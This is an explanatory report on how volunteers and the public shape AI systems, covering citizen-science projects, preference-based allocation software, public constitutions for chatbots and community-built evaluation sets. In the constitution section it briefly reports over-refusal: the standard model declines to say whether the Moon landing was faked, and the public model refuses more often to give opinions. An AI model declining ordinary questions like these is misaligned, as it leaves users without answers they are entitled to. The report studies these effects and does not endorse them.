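An experiment on Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project in Tanzania, suggests that removing pictures with no animals can make volunteers leave sooner. *Blank and non-blank images in Snapshot Serengeti*, a post from MICO, a research project that worked with Zooniverse, describes the experiment. In July 2015, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups that saw 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent blank pictures, or to a control group that saw the usual 71 per cent.

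Average sessions grew longer as the share of blanks rose, and one volunteer compared the work to "panning for gold". In the 1,506 sessions analysed, people who saw no blanks had significantly shorter sessions than those in the 80 per cent and control groups, but differences between neighbouring groups were not significant.

Longer sessions don't necessarily mean more useful work. Someone who looks at 100 pictures, 80 of them blank, sees 20 animals, while someone who stops after 40 pictures with no blanks sees 40. MICO acknowledges this in another post and argues that adding known blanks is justified only if the project gains more classifications than it wastes. The researchers also compare the effect to a fruit machine that rarely pays out. That should make a project hesitate to add blanks on purpose, because volunteers give their time on the understanding that it is needed.

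Galaxy Zoo volunteers responded differently to losing the easy images. Gal, Segal and colleagues (2022), in *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, studied 4,971 people who could choose between the ordinary version of the site and one that prioritised galaxies that were hard for the model to classify. The researchers randomly divided those who chose the second version into five groups. At the start of each session, four groups saw a message about working with the model and the fifth saw none.

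People on the ordinary site classified 19.48 galaxies on average. Those who got hard galaxies and no message classified 36.00. The most effective message explained that computers were handling the easy galaxies and added, "We need you to classify the hard ones!" People who saw it classified 46.36.

Self-selection weakens the comparison with the ordinary site, since keener volunteers may have preferred the new version. When Gal and colleagues matched people who had behaved similarly during their sessions, hard galaxies still made a significant difference to how often people returned if they came with the message, but no longer did without it. The comparison between 46.36 and 36.00 is stronger because people were assigned to the groups at random, but the researchers excluded 456 people who had opted out of the messages. This may make the messages look more effective than they were, since nobody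 in the group without messages could be excluded for the same reason.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because even a dull Galaxy Zoo image shows a galaxy, whereas a blank picture makes the next picture of a lion more exciting. Galaxy Zoo also told volunteers why their work had become harder. In *Making sense of fossils and artefacts*, a review of projects that combine volunteers with machine learning, Eijkelboom, Schulp and colleagues (2025) warn that people may lose interest if they feel a model is fully automating their contribution.

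### Models that label without volunteers' examples

Until recently, a project needed volunteers' labels before it could train a model to do some of the labelling. General-purpose vision-language models, which can process images and text, may need only written instructions. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (Tanoglidis, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared one with volunteers in the difficult search for very faint dwarf galaxies that orbit the Milky Way. People had to consider several plots of each candidate together to decide whether it was a galaxy or junk.

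More than 1,650 Zooniverse volunteers had provided over 1.1 million classifications, 25 for each candidate. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini instructions similar to the volunteers' but no example images. They ran it on the same 43,677 candidates and compared its answers with the volunteers' classifications.

The model did well on clear cases, where more than 85 per cent or fewer than 15 per cent of volunteers had said "dwarf". Volunteers had accepted 95 per cent of the candidates it labelled as dwarfs, and it found 89 per cent of all the candidates they had accepted. It also recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies. A model like this could replace a lot of volunteers' sorting in a project that mainly needs to remove false candidates.

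The model was much less useful for candidates that divided the volunteers. Its reported confidence was high for only 135 of the 12,599 candidates it labeled dwarfs. The researchers also ran it ten times on each of 4,000 candidates to see whether its answers would split as people's do. On average, it labeled a candidate a dwarf in more of the runs when more volunteers had done so. But candidates with the same mix of model answers included some that most volunteers had accepted and others that most had rejected, so ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for a soft label from ten people.

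This may be a limitation of the model rather than of the approach. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini, a small model, partly for its low cost, and they did not give it examples. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which several vision-language models together matched experts at identifying merging galaxies. The comparison with volunteers measures how often the model agrees with them, not how often it is correct, so a better model could be marked wrong when it was right and the volunteers were wrong.

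### What is left for volunteers

Routine sorting is the easiest work to hand over to a model. Euclid, a European space telescope, will eventually produce detailed images of about 100 million galaxies, far too many for volunteers to sort. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) describe using 2.9 million annotations, which 9,976 volunteers provided over a month, to adapt the Zoobot model to the new images. The model then produced all the measurements in a catalogue of 378,000 galaxies. The catalogue took weeks to produce, whereas earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues had taken at least three and a half years.

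These results still depend on the volunteers' work. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (2025), a companion paper on data processing, reports that the developers had already trained Zoobot on more than 100 million votes from earlier Galaxy Zoo campaigns. People who classified galaxies before the Euclid telescope launched therefore helped train a model for it.

Volunteers may remain useful for unusual images. *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) reports that they are particularly good at recognising rare or ambiguous sources of radio waves, and that combining volunteers with AI works better on complex shapes than automated software alone. These early results come from about 97,000 classifications, and the paper compares volunteers with existing software rather than with the newest general-purpose models.

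People also notice things that nobody asked about. *The training–discovery paradox* sorts 206 discoveries from citizen science into those a project was looking for, unexpected finds made during a set task, and finds entirely outside a project's expectations. An example of the last kind is Hanny's Voorwerp, a glowing cloud of gas that a Dutch schoolteacher noticed while classifying galaxies. A model that only predicts answers to a fixed list of questions cannot report such a cloud.

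Volunteers who want to investigate an odd object need its coordinates as well as a picture and a list of answers. At first, Cosmic Dawn didn't give them the galaxies' coordinates, because the survey team was keeping its data private until it had published its own papers. After volunteers gave feedback, the team released the coordinates and linked each image to an interactive map of the sky. The number of classifications peaked in the week of the announcement.

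None of this helps with images that volunteers never see. The Euclid catalogue includes 184,395 smaller or fainter galaxies that the team chose not to show volunteers. Without volunteer labels for these galaxies, the team could not measure the model's accuracy on them, so it relied on experts' visual checks.

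## Turning contributors' preferences into rules a model follows

Weighting contributors by their accuracy requires correct answers to compare theirs against. Experts can provide these for questions such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms, but not for preferences such as which food pantry should get a van full of bread. Two people who know all the facts may still disagree about the pantry because one cares more about poverty and the other about how far the driver has to go.

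To make a system follow people's preferences, developers have to express those preferences in a form a computer can apply and decide what happens when people disagree. They can, for example, fit a formula to each person's choices or edit people's statements into written instructions.

### A formula for each person

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive each donation, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted software to lighten the work and spread the food more evenly, but sending food where people needed it most could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

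*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing the software with people from every part of this chain. The 23 participants were three staff members, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteer drivers, counting a couple who took part together as one. Those from outside the charity had answered an email sent to its contacts. The researchers offered participants $10 an hour, and 15 of the 23 completed all the individual sessions.

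The researchers chose eight factors that people had mentioned in an earlier study and for which reliable data existed. They included travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation last received food. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of organisations and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. A program searched for the weights that best reproduced her choices:

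score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is an organisation's value on one factor, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the participant seems to give that factor. Suppose a participant's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. A pantry with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5 scores 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. A closer shelter with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the pantry gets the food. If a driver gave poverty the same weight but travel time a weight of −6, the pantry would score −0.6 and the shelter 0.3, so the shelter would get the food.

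The method allows for some inconsistency by treating each choice as the result of the two scores plus random noise. When the scores are close, it predicts that either option is almost equally likely to be chosen.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who compared their rules with the fitted formula, 10 chose the formula and 5 chose their own rules. One man from a recipient organisation kept his rules even though they matched 76 per cent of his answers to new questions and the formula matched 90 per cent. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

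The way researchers ask can also change the preference they record. One staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas, but when she chose between paired options she favoured short journeys, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She picked the formula fitted to her choices because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

### The Borda count

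When a donation comes in, the software uses each participant's formula to rank all the eligible organisations. It then combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points based on position. With m options, the option in position k gets m − k points, so with three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

Suppose three people rank the options X, Y, Z and two people rank them Y, Z, X:

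| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| Z | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Y wins 7 to 6, although three of the five people rank X first and X would win the kind of majority vote that many projects use for labels. Either result can be defended, because a majority prefers X, but the other two people rank it last, while everyone ranks Y first or second.

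Small changes to the voting rule or the list of options can reverse the result. If first place earned 4 points instead of 2, X would win by 12 to 11. If someone removed Z before the vote, X would win by 3 to 2, although nobody had changed their mind about X or Y. Choosing the rule and the options is therefore as much a design decision as choosing the factors, and developers usually make it.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and works well despite errors in the estimated preferences. They explained it to participants at a workshop and in interviews, and people generally liked it, with one calling it "very democratic". But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, and one of them said this was why he was okay with it. Accepting the rule in this way is a weaker endorsement than choosing it from several rules whose effects they had seen.

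Participants had more say over how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the vote to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. They said they favoured staff because staff ran the operation and knew the whole system. The researchers used these averages and split each group's share equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100 and each volunteer about 3.

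### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
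| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The fall in the Gini index is less impressive than it looks, because picking organisations at random would have lowered it to 32. The other rows are better evidence for the algorithm. It sent food to poorer areas and still shortened the typical drive, so the tradeoff was milder than the charity had feared.

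However, the test compared an algorithm with busy dispatchers, who tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. Software that considered all 380 organisations might have beaten them even if the researchers had made up the weights themselves. The study doesn't compare the algorithm with such software, so it doesn't show what the participants' preferences added. A replay also can't show whether an organisation would have accepted the food or whether a driver would have signed up for the trip. When the paper appeared, the researchers had not yet tried the system on live donations.

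The software recommends twelve organisations and leaves the choice to a dispatcher, which almost all participants preferred to full automation. One staff member pointed out that a computer would never know that someone at a particular place "loves peaches". Participants also said the process made them trust the algorithm more, though their trust doesn't show whether it allocates food well.

Staff had assumed that drivers would care most about travel time, but the formulas showed that volunteers' priorities differed. One volunteer's formula gave travel time most of the weight, while another's gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One staff member thought they ended up hearing from the people who care.

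The people who ate the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers relied on employees of the recipient organisations to represent their interests. The charity had also defined the problem before the participants were involved. They could weigh poverty against distance, but they could not use a formula to say that the charity should recruit more drivers. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects more broadly to such projects, arguing that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm.

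### Written principles for a chatbot

Fitting a formula works for a decision with eight factors, but a chatbot's answer to a question about grief or tax has no set list of factors. Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic, instead uses a list of written principles, which developers call a constitution.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model drafts answers, revises them to fit the principles, and trains on the revisions. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These picks replace human ratings as the reward signal, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers can therefore change the model's behaviour by changing the list of principles, without rating thousands of answers by hand.

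Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, used this method to train a model on principles from the American public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected this way.

The team worked with a survey company to recruit participants rather than relying on volunteers who found the project themselves. They selected 1,002 people to match US adults on age, gender, income and region, which avoids much of the self-selection that affected amai! and the feminicide project. But they couldn't balance the sample by race, because the company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI after getting poor data from such people in a pilot.

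Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before adding anything, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. People in pilots without examples had been confused about what to write, so the team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

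### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The researchers cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and requests that a constitution can't fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a written principle doesn't give a model a way to report a crime.

They then needed a rule for choosing among the 275. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, with about 65 and 35 per cent of the people. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support, a measure called group-aware consensus:

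consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 98 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 81 per cent of all participants support it, so it would win a majority vote, but its consensus score is only 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, which is below the effective cutoff of 0.723. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would also narrowly fail, with a score of 0.72.

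The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, which would be too low to pass.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted to compare the two constitutions fairly and to avoid giving the training software a document of a length it hadn't been used with. That is sensible for an experiment, but the length of the company's list determined how much of the public's list they kept.

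Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Merging kept an idea from counting twice because several people had typed it. However, the finished constitution didn't record which principles mattered more to people, and it had no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

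### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. They found that the two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution had more about impartiality, clear language and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

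| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating from people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's abilities. Both models are far weaker than today's, but comparing them is still informative because they differed only in their constitutions.

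Paid raters also compared the models on harm. The public model scored 0 and the standard one 22. The paper labels these scores "harmfulness" in its table and "harmlessness" in its text, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons.

The most striking result is the public model's lower bias on BBQ, which asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility. But a model that has learned to be impartial, as the public asked, may decline to guess more often, and that alone would improve its score. A separate test that compared the models' answers with opinion surveys provides some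 evidence for this. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it refused more often to give an opinion.

In other cases, the public model was more direct. When asked whether the Moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

Nobody traced any of these differences to a particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, notes that the question was still open. The experiment is good evidence that replacing the principles changes the model, but weaker evidence that public involvement itself matters, because a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis on impartiality might have had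 the same effect.

### Decisions the developers kept

The participants wrote the statements and voted on them, which gave them more influence than ranking a list someone else had written. The researchers decided who counted as the public, which statements to delete, how to score the rest, where to put the cutoff and how to word the result. They listed these decisions and published the data, so critics can try a different cutoff. But participants couldn't debate one another on the site, and they didn't see examples of how a model might apply a principle. Examples matter because two people who agree that a chatbot should be "helpful" may want opposite answers to the same question.

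*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose also apply to those who disagreed. The consensus score reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, a principle with 90 per cent support in the larger group and 81 per cent in the smaller one would pass, and it would apply to the almost one-fifth of the smaller group who did not support it.

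### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has tried a different approach with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. After pilot studies mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They did not review the Model Spec itself. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and drafted changes to the document.

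On average, participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with the rankings of a model applying the Spec. This figure isn't an approval rate for the Spec, and some of the agreement might have occurred whatever the Spec said, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

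After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't seen, such as whether a permissive rule could enable large-scale manipulation. That is a fair reason for a company to keep the final decision, but it is harder to defend not asking participants whether the proposals matched what they meant, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, OpenAI consulted its participants, while Huang's participants helped to create the candidate rules. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still says it is investing in collective alignment.

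Anthropic still writes its main constitution itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers for feedback. The legal essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document makes Anthropic the decision-maker and is so thorough that open questions look settled.

Anthropic now asks for opinions on a much larger scale than it did for the public constitution. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) mentions asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work, but someone still has to decide what a chatbot should do about that. The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the earlier experiment, continues to press for public input and warns in *Democracy and AI* that otherwise "private defaults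 become global rules".

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reused the public constitution in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* to test whether it matters whose preferences a model learns from. They took an existing dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers and used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies, to pick a panel of 145 raters that matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They trained some small Llama models on the panel's ratings and others on everyone's, then compared how well the models' behaviour fitted the constitution's 75 clauses.

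The models trained on the panel's ratings came first under six methods of combining the results, including the Borda count, so the choice among these methods didn't affect which models won.

Sana and colleagues also tested a version that kept everyone's ratings but weighted each person by their chance of being selected for the panel. Suppose a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of 20 must have 10 of each. A graduate's chance is 10/80 and a non-graduate's is 10/20, so the non-graduate's ratings count four times as much. This version beat the unweighted one but not the panel. The panel resembled the US public only in its demographics, since some raters were from other countries. The model's close fit to principles that one sample of Americans approved also doesn't show that Americans would prefer to use it.

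All these methods produce a single set of rules that leaves out the views of people who lost the vote. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose keeping those views in. Using Denmark as their example, they propose that countries building their own AI models treat the model's constitution as a continuing project, similar to citizen science. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the main one, with a note of who supported it and why.

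Any participant could ask for a provision to be marked as contested, but would have to show that the disagreement had survived informed discussion, belonged to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The body would review contested provisions regularly and could promote the minority's wording. The statement with 98 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other might then enter the constitution in two versions instead of being left out. Developers would still have to choose how the model acts on it, for example by presenting both views or defaulting to the main version.

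Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deliberative body. Working out how a country would fill those seats is the harder problem. Beltoft and colleagues have not yet trained a model on a constitution written this way.

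## Tests that contributors design

Written principles set out how a model should behave, but developers need a test to find out whether it does. Most tests use an evaluation set, and whoever labels that set decides which answers count as correct. If contributors relabel the set or choose different items, a different model can rank first even though the models haven't changed.

### How new labels can reverse a ranking

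Suppose two models score Wikipedia edits from 0 to 1, with higher scores for edits they rate as bad. "Bad" could mean that someone reverted (undid) the edit or that experienced editors think it damages the article.

| Edit | Model A | Model B | Reverted? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an obscenity | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Adds a false date that nobody notices | 0.7 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
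| Removes vandalism, but the vandal puts it back | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Corrects a spelling | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | No |

Developers often compare such models by AUC, the measure used for the brain scans in braindr. Here you can work it out by counting the pairs in which the bad edit scores higher:

AUC = pairs in the right order / all pairs of one bad and one acceptable edit

A tie counts as half. If "bad" means reverted, the bad edits are the obscenity and the removal of vandalism. Model B scores both above the other two edits, so its AUC is 4/4 = 1. Model A scores the removal of vandalism below the false date, so its AUC is 3/4 = 0.75. If "bad" means damaging, the bad edits are the obscenity and the false date, so Model A's AUC is 1 and Model B's is 0.75.

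AUC is short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of bad edits a model catches against the share of acceptable edits it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A high AUC means that the model ranks edits well, but volunteers could still get too many false alarms if the developers chose a poor threshold.

### How Wikibench works

Wikipedia has had to choose between two models of this kind. Its volunteers use ORES, a system that hosts AI models, to find damaging edits. Reviewing every edit to every language edition would take an estimated 483 hours of work a day, and the ORES model for damaging edits could cut that by 90 per cent. The labels for training and testing ORES came from Wikilabels, a website outside Wikipedia where a single editor labelled each edit and could not discuss it with others.

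*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Wikipedia editors build an evaluation set together. The researchers first consulted eight Wikipedians, who wanted to label edits as part of their normal work and to discuss the difficult ones. The tool therefore adds a small form to the page where editors already compare an article before and after a change. Editors mark whether the change is damaging and whether it was made in good or bad faith. They can also mark their confidence as low and add a note.

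In Wikibench, each edit gets two kinds of label. An individual label records one editor's view, and only that editor can change it. The primary label records what the group has agreed on. It starts as the first editor's label, and any editor can then change it. Wikibench encourages discussion when someone disagrees with the primary label, and it notifies earlier labellers if that label changes. Each edit has its own discussion page, and a shared list shows which edits have caused the most disagreement.

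Kuo and colleagues decided against setting the primary label by majority vote because Wikipedia's norms favor discussion over polling. The individual labels remain in the dataset, so researchers could still calculate soft labels from them. When people disagree about a label, their confidence helps explain why. If most are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if all are confident, they probably hold different views about what Wikipedia should allow.

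### What twelve editors changed

Twelve editors of the English Wikipedia used Wikibench for a week in 2023. They agreed to give at least ten labels and join three discussions a day on five of the days. The payment was $150, which some declined. They labelled 757 edits, and 57 per cent of these got labels from at least two people. Everyone did more than the minimum, and half gave more than three times the required number of labels.

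Discussion sometimes gave labellers knowledge they lacked. An editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with a picture added to an article about a South-East Asian coffee. An editor in Singapore had noted that the picture showed a company logo and so broke copyright, and the first editor came to agree.

The editors also rewrote the definitions. One edit had added links to a passage that was already full of them, and the editors couldn't agree on whether this was damage or just poor style. The researchers had defined damage only by whether the edit "causes damage to the article or not", which didn't help. After a discussion, the editors wrote a longer definition, based on how the article compares with its version before the edit, not with the best possible version. An edit that makes the article neither better nor worse counts as "not damaging".

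The editors in Kuo and colleagues' project changed the page themselves, whereas in the feminicide project researchers turned the discussions into a revised scheme. The editors also decided to leave out edits that administrators had since hidden from the public, so that anyone could inspect the whole set. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, the editors owned these decisions. They did not choose the two questions about damage and intent, which Kuo and colleagues had carried over from Wikilabels.

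To check the labels, the researchers included 90 edits that already had labels from Wikilabels. The Wikibench labels differed from these on 33 edits, 27 over damage and 18 over intent, with some over both. Five other editors then labelled the 33 edits on an ordinary Wikipedia page, without knowing the earlier answers. Their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels.

This is decent evidence that a second group of editors would reach similar conclusions. But all five had shown interest in joining the original study, and they also settled their labels by discussion, so they may have agreed with the first group partly because they were similar people using a similar method.

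### ORES against its intended replacement

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, had built a newer model called Revert-Risk to replace the ORES models. It learned from which edits had been reverted, so nobody had to label edits by hand. Its developers also used reverts to test it, and reported that it beat ORES in almost all scenarios.

On the editors' 757 edits, however, ORES did better than Revert-Risk. ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, so ORES put 16 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order and Revert-Risk 21 per cent. Revert-Risk was also more likely to flag harmless edits. In one case, an editor was removing vandalism that the vandal kept restoring. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the editor's change would be reverted, but a patroller who relied on that score would have suspected the wrong person.

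Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. By a standard approximation, it could move each score by about 0.03 in either direction with this many edits. That calculation assumes a random sample, though, and the editors mostly added whatever they came across while patrolling. They marked 61 per cent of the edits as damaging, far more than on Wikipedia as a whole. AUC doesn't depend on that share, but it depends on which edits are in the set, and a harmless edit that attracts a patroller's attention is probably harder to classify than a routine spelling correction. Some of the editors may also have found edits with filters that run on ORES, which could distort its score. The editors attached a warning to the dataset that it is not a representative sample.

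ORES had other advantages. Editors had labelled its training data for damage and intent, the same two judgements used in the test, while Revert-Risk was trained to predict something else. The 90 edits from Wikilabels make up 12 per cent of the test, and some of them may have been in ORES's training data. Aaron Halfaker, who co-wrote the study, had also published research on ORES and was arguing against its replacement during the study.

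The result shows that predicting reverts is a poor substitute for predicting damage, which the developers could not have discovered with a test that treated the two as the same. It doesn't show that ORES is the better technology, because a new model trained on editors' labels might beat both models.

### Which model Wikipedia uses now

Halfaker made his case on a Wikimedia mailing list in September 2023 and asked whether the community had discussed the change. Luca Toscano, an engineer, replied that most of the old models had been trained on years-old data and that the team had never retrained them. Chris, another team member, added that years of work on separate models had covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis, while Revert-Risk could serve all of them. Chris's argument is strong, because the alternative to Revert-Risk for editors of a small Wikipedia was no model at all, and the Wikibench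 test covered only English.

Revert-Risk mostly went to wikis that had no older model. The team added Revert-Risk filters to 20 Wikipedias in 2025, including the Indonesian, Turkish and Welsh ones but not the English one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recent Changes ORES Enabled Revert Risk Powered Filters Rollout Plan*, a page on the engineers' task tracker. A request to extend the filters to nearly all wikis, Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, was still open in March 2026.

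English Wikipedia therefore still appears to use the older damage and intent models in its list of recent changes, although they now run on a newer system, Lift Wing. The evidence is indirect and dates from spring 2026. The Wikibench result probably had little to do with this. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters* describes the new filter as a complement to the old ones, and the engineers discussed starting with wikis that had no filters so that patrollers on other wikis wouldn't have too many filters.

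### Rubrics for pictures of cultural objects

A picture can be wrong in several ways at once, so a single label may not be enough to judge it. Contributors can instead help write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good picture must meet. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) did this with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in southern India. Each group discussed two objects that members of the research team had chosen.

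In hour-long online workshops, participants reviewed AI images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They explained whether each image was fit to represent the object in public, then listed the criteria that mattered most. Participants in the UK received £75, and those in India received 500 rupees (less than £5).

The researchers turned the comments into 48 yes-or-no criteria across six rubrics. The guide cane rubric requires a straight stick about five feet long with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It rules out curved handles, wooden walking sticks and candy cane stripes. An image has to meet every criterion to pass.

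Many of the criteria came from using the objects. Participants from Tamil Nadu wanted to see the leather straps on a mridangam, a type of drum, because players use them to tune the drum. Other criteria were based on preference. Braille notetakers, which blind people use to read and write notes by touch, come with either a standard keyboard or a braille one. Participants wanted pictures to show the braille one, so an accurate photograph of a notetaker with a standard keyboard could fail.

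The researchers left out anything that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a cane could have red reflective tape. This kept the rubrics short, but it means the test can't record a minority's view. Unlike the Wikipedia editors, participants had no chance to settle these disagreements among themselves.

When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority view on more than 80 per cent of the images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this test favours the rubrics, which came from comments on those same images. Participants disagreed on a third of the images, so no rubric could have matched every participant's view.

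### Automated scoring with the rubrics

Developers need to score thousands of images, so Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics. They generated 50 new images of each object with five image generators and compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of a researcher who had run the workshops. The last column below shows the agreement with the researcher that would result from failing every image.

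| Object | Images that passed by hand | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement from failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 78 to 88 per cent, but most of the images were bad, so rejecting every image would have done at least as well for every object except the guide cane. The separate results for good images are therefore more useful. GPT-4o accepted 87 per cent of the good sarees but only 22 per cent of the good pallanguzhi boards, or about two out of nine.

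It was reliable on simple features, such as whether a cane was white (98 per cent agreement), but agreement was only 39 per cent on whether the dots formed valid braille. If a rubric requires an image to meet every criterion, one wrong answer is enough to fail a good image.

The workshop participants did not score any of the new images, so the study measures how well GPT-4o matched a researcher's use of the rubrics, not how well it would match the communities' own scoring. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one may be better at reading braille in a picture.

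Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write its own rubrics. For the saree, it produced much the same list as the participants. For the braille notetaker, its rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. The researchers suggest showing a model's draft to community members first, and holding full workshops only if they find serious mistakes. That seems a sensible way to save people's time, although a draft could steer them away from criteria they would have thought of on their own.

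### WinoQueer

Contributors can also decide which harms a test covers. For the bias test *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes that had harmed them. Earlier bias tests had mostly relied on crowdworkers from the general public, and some treated LGBTQ+ people as a single group.

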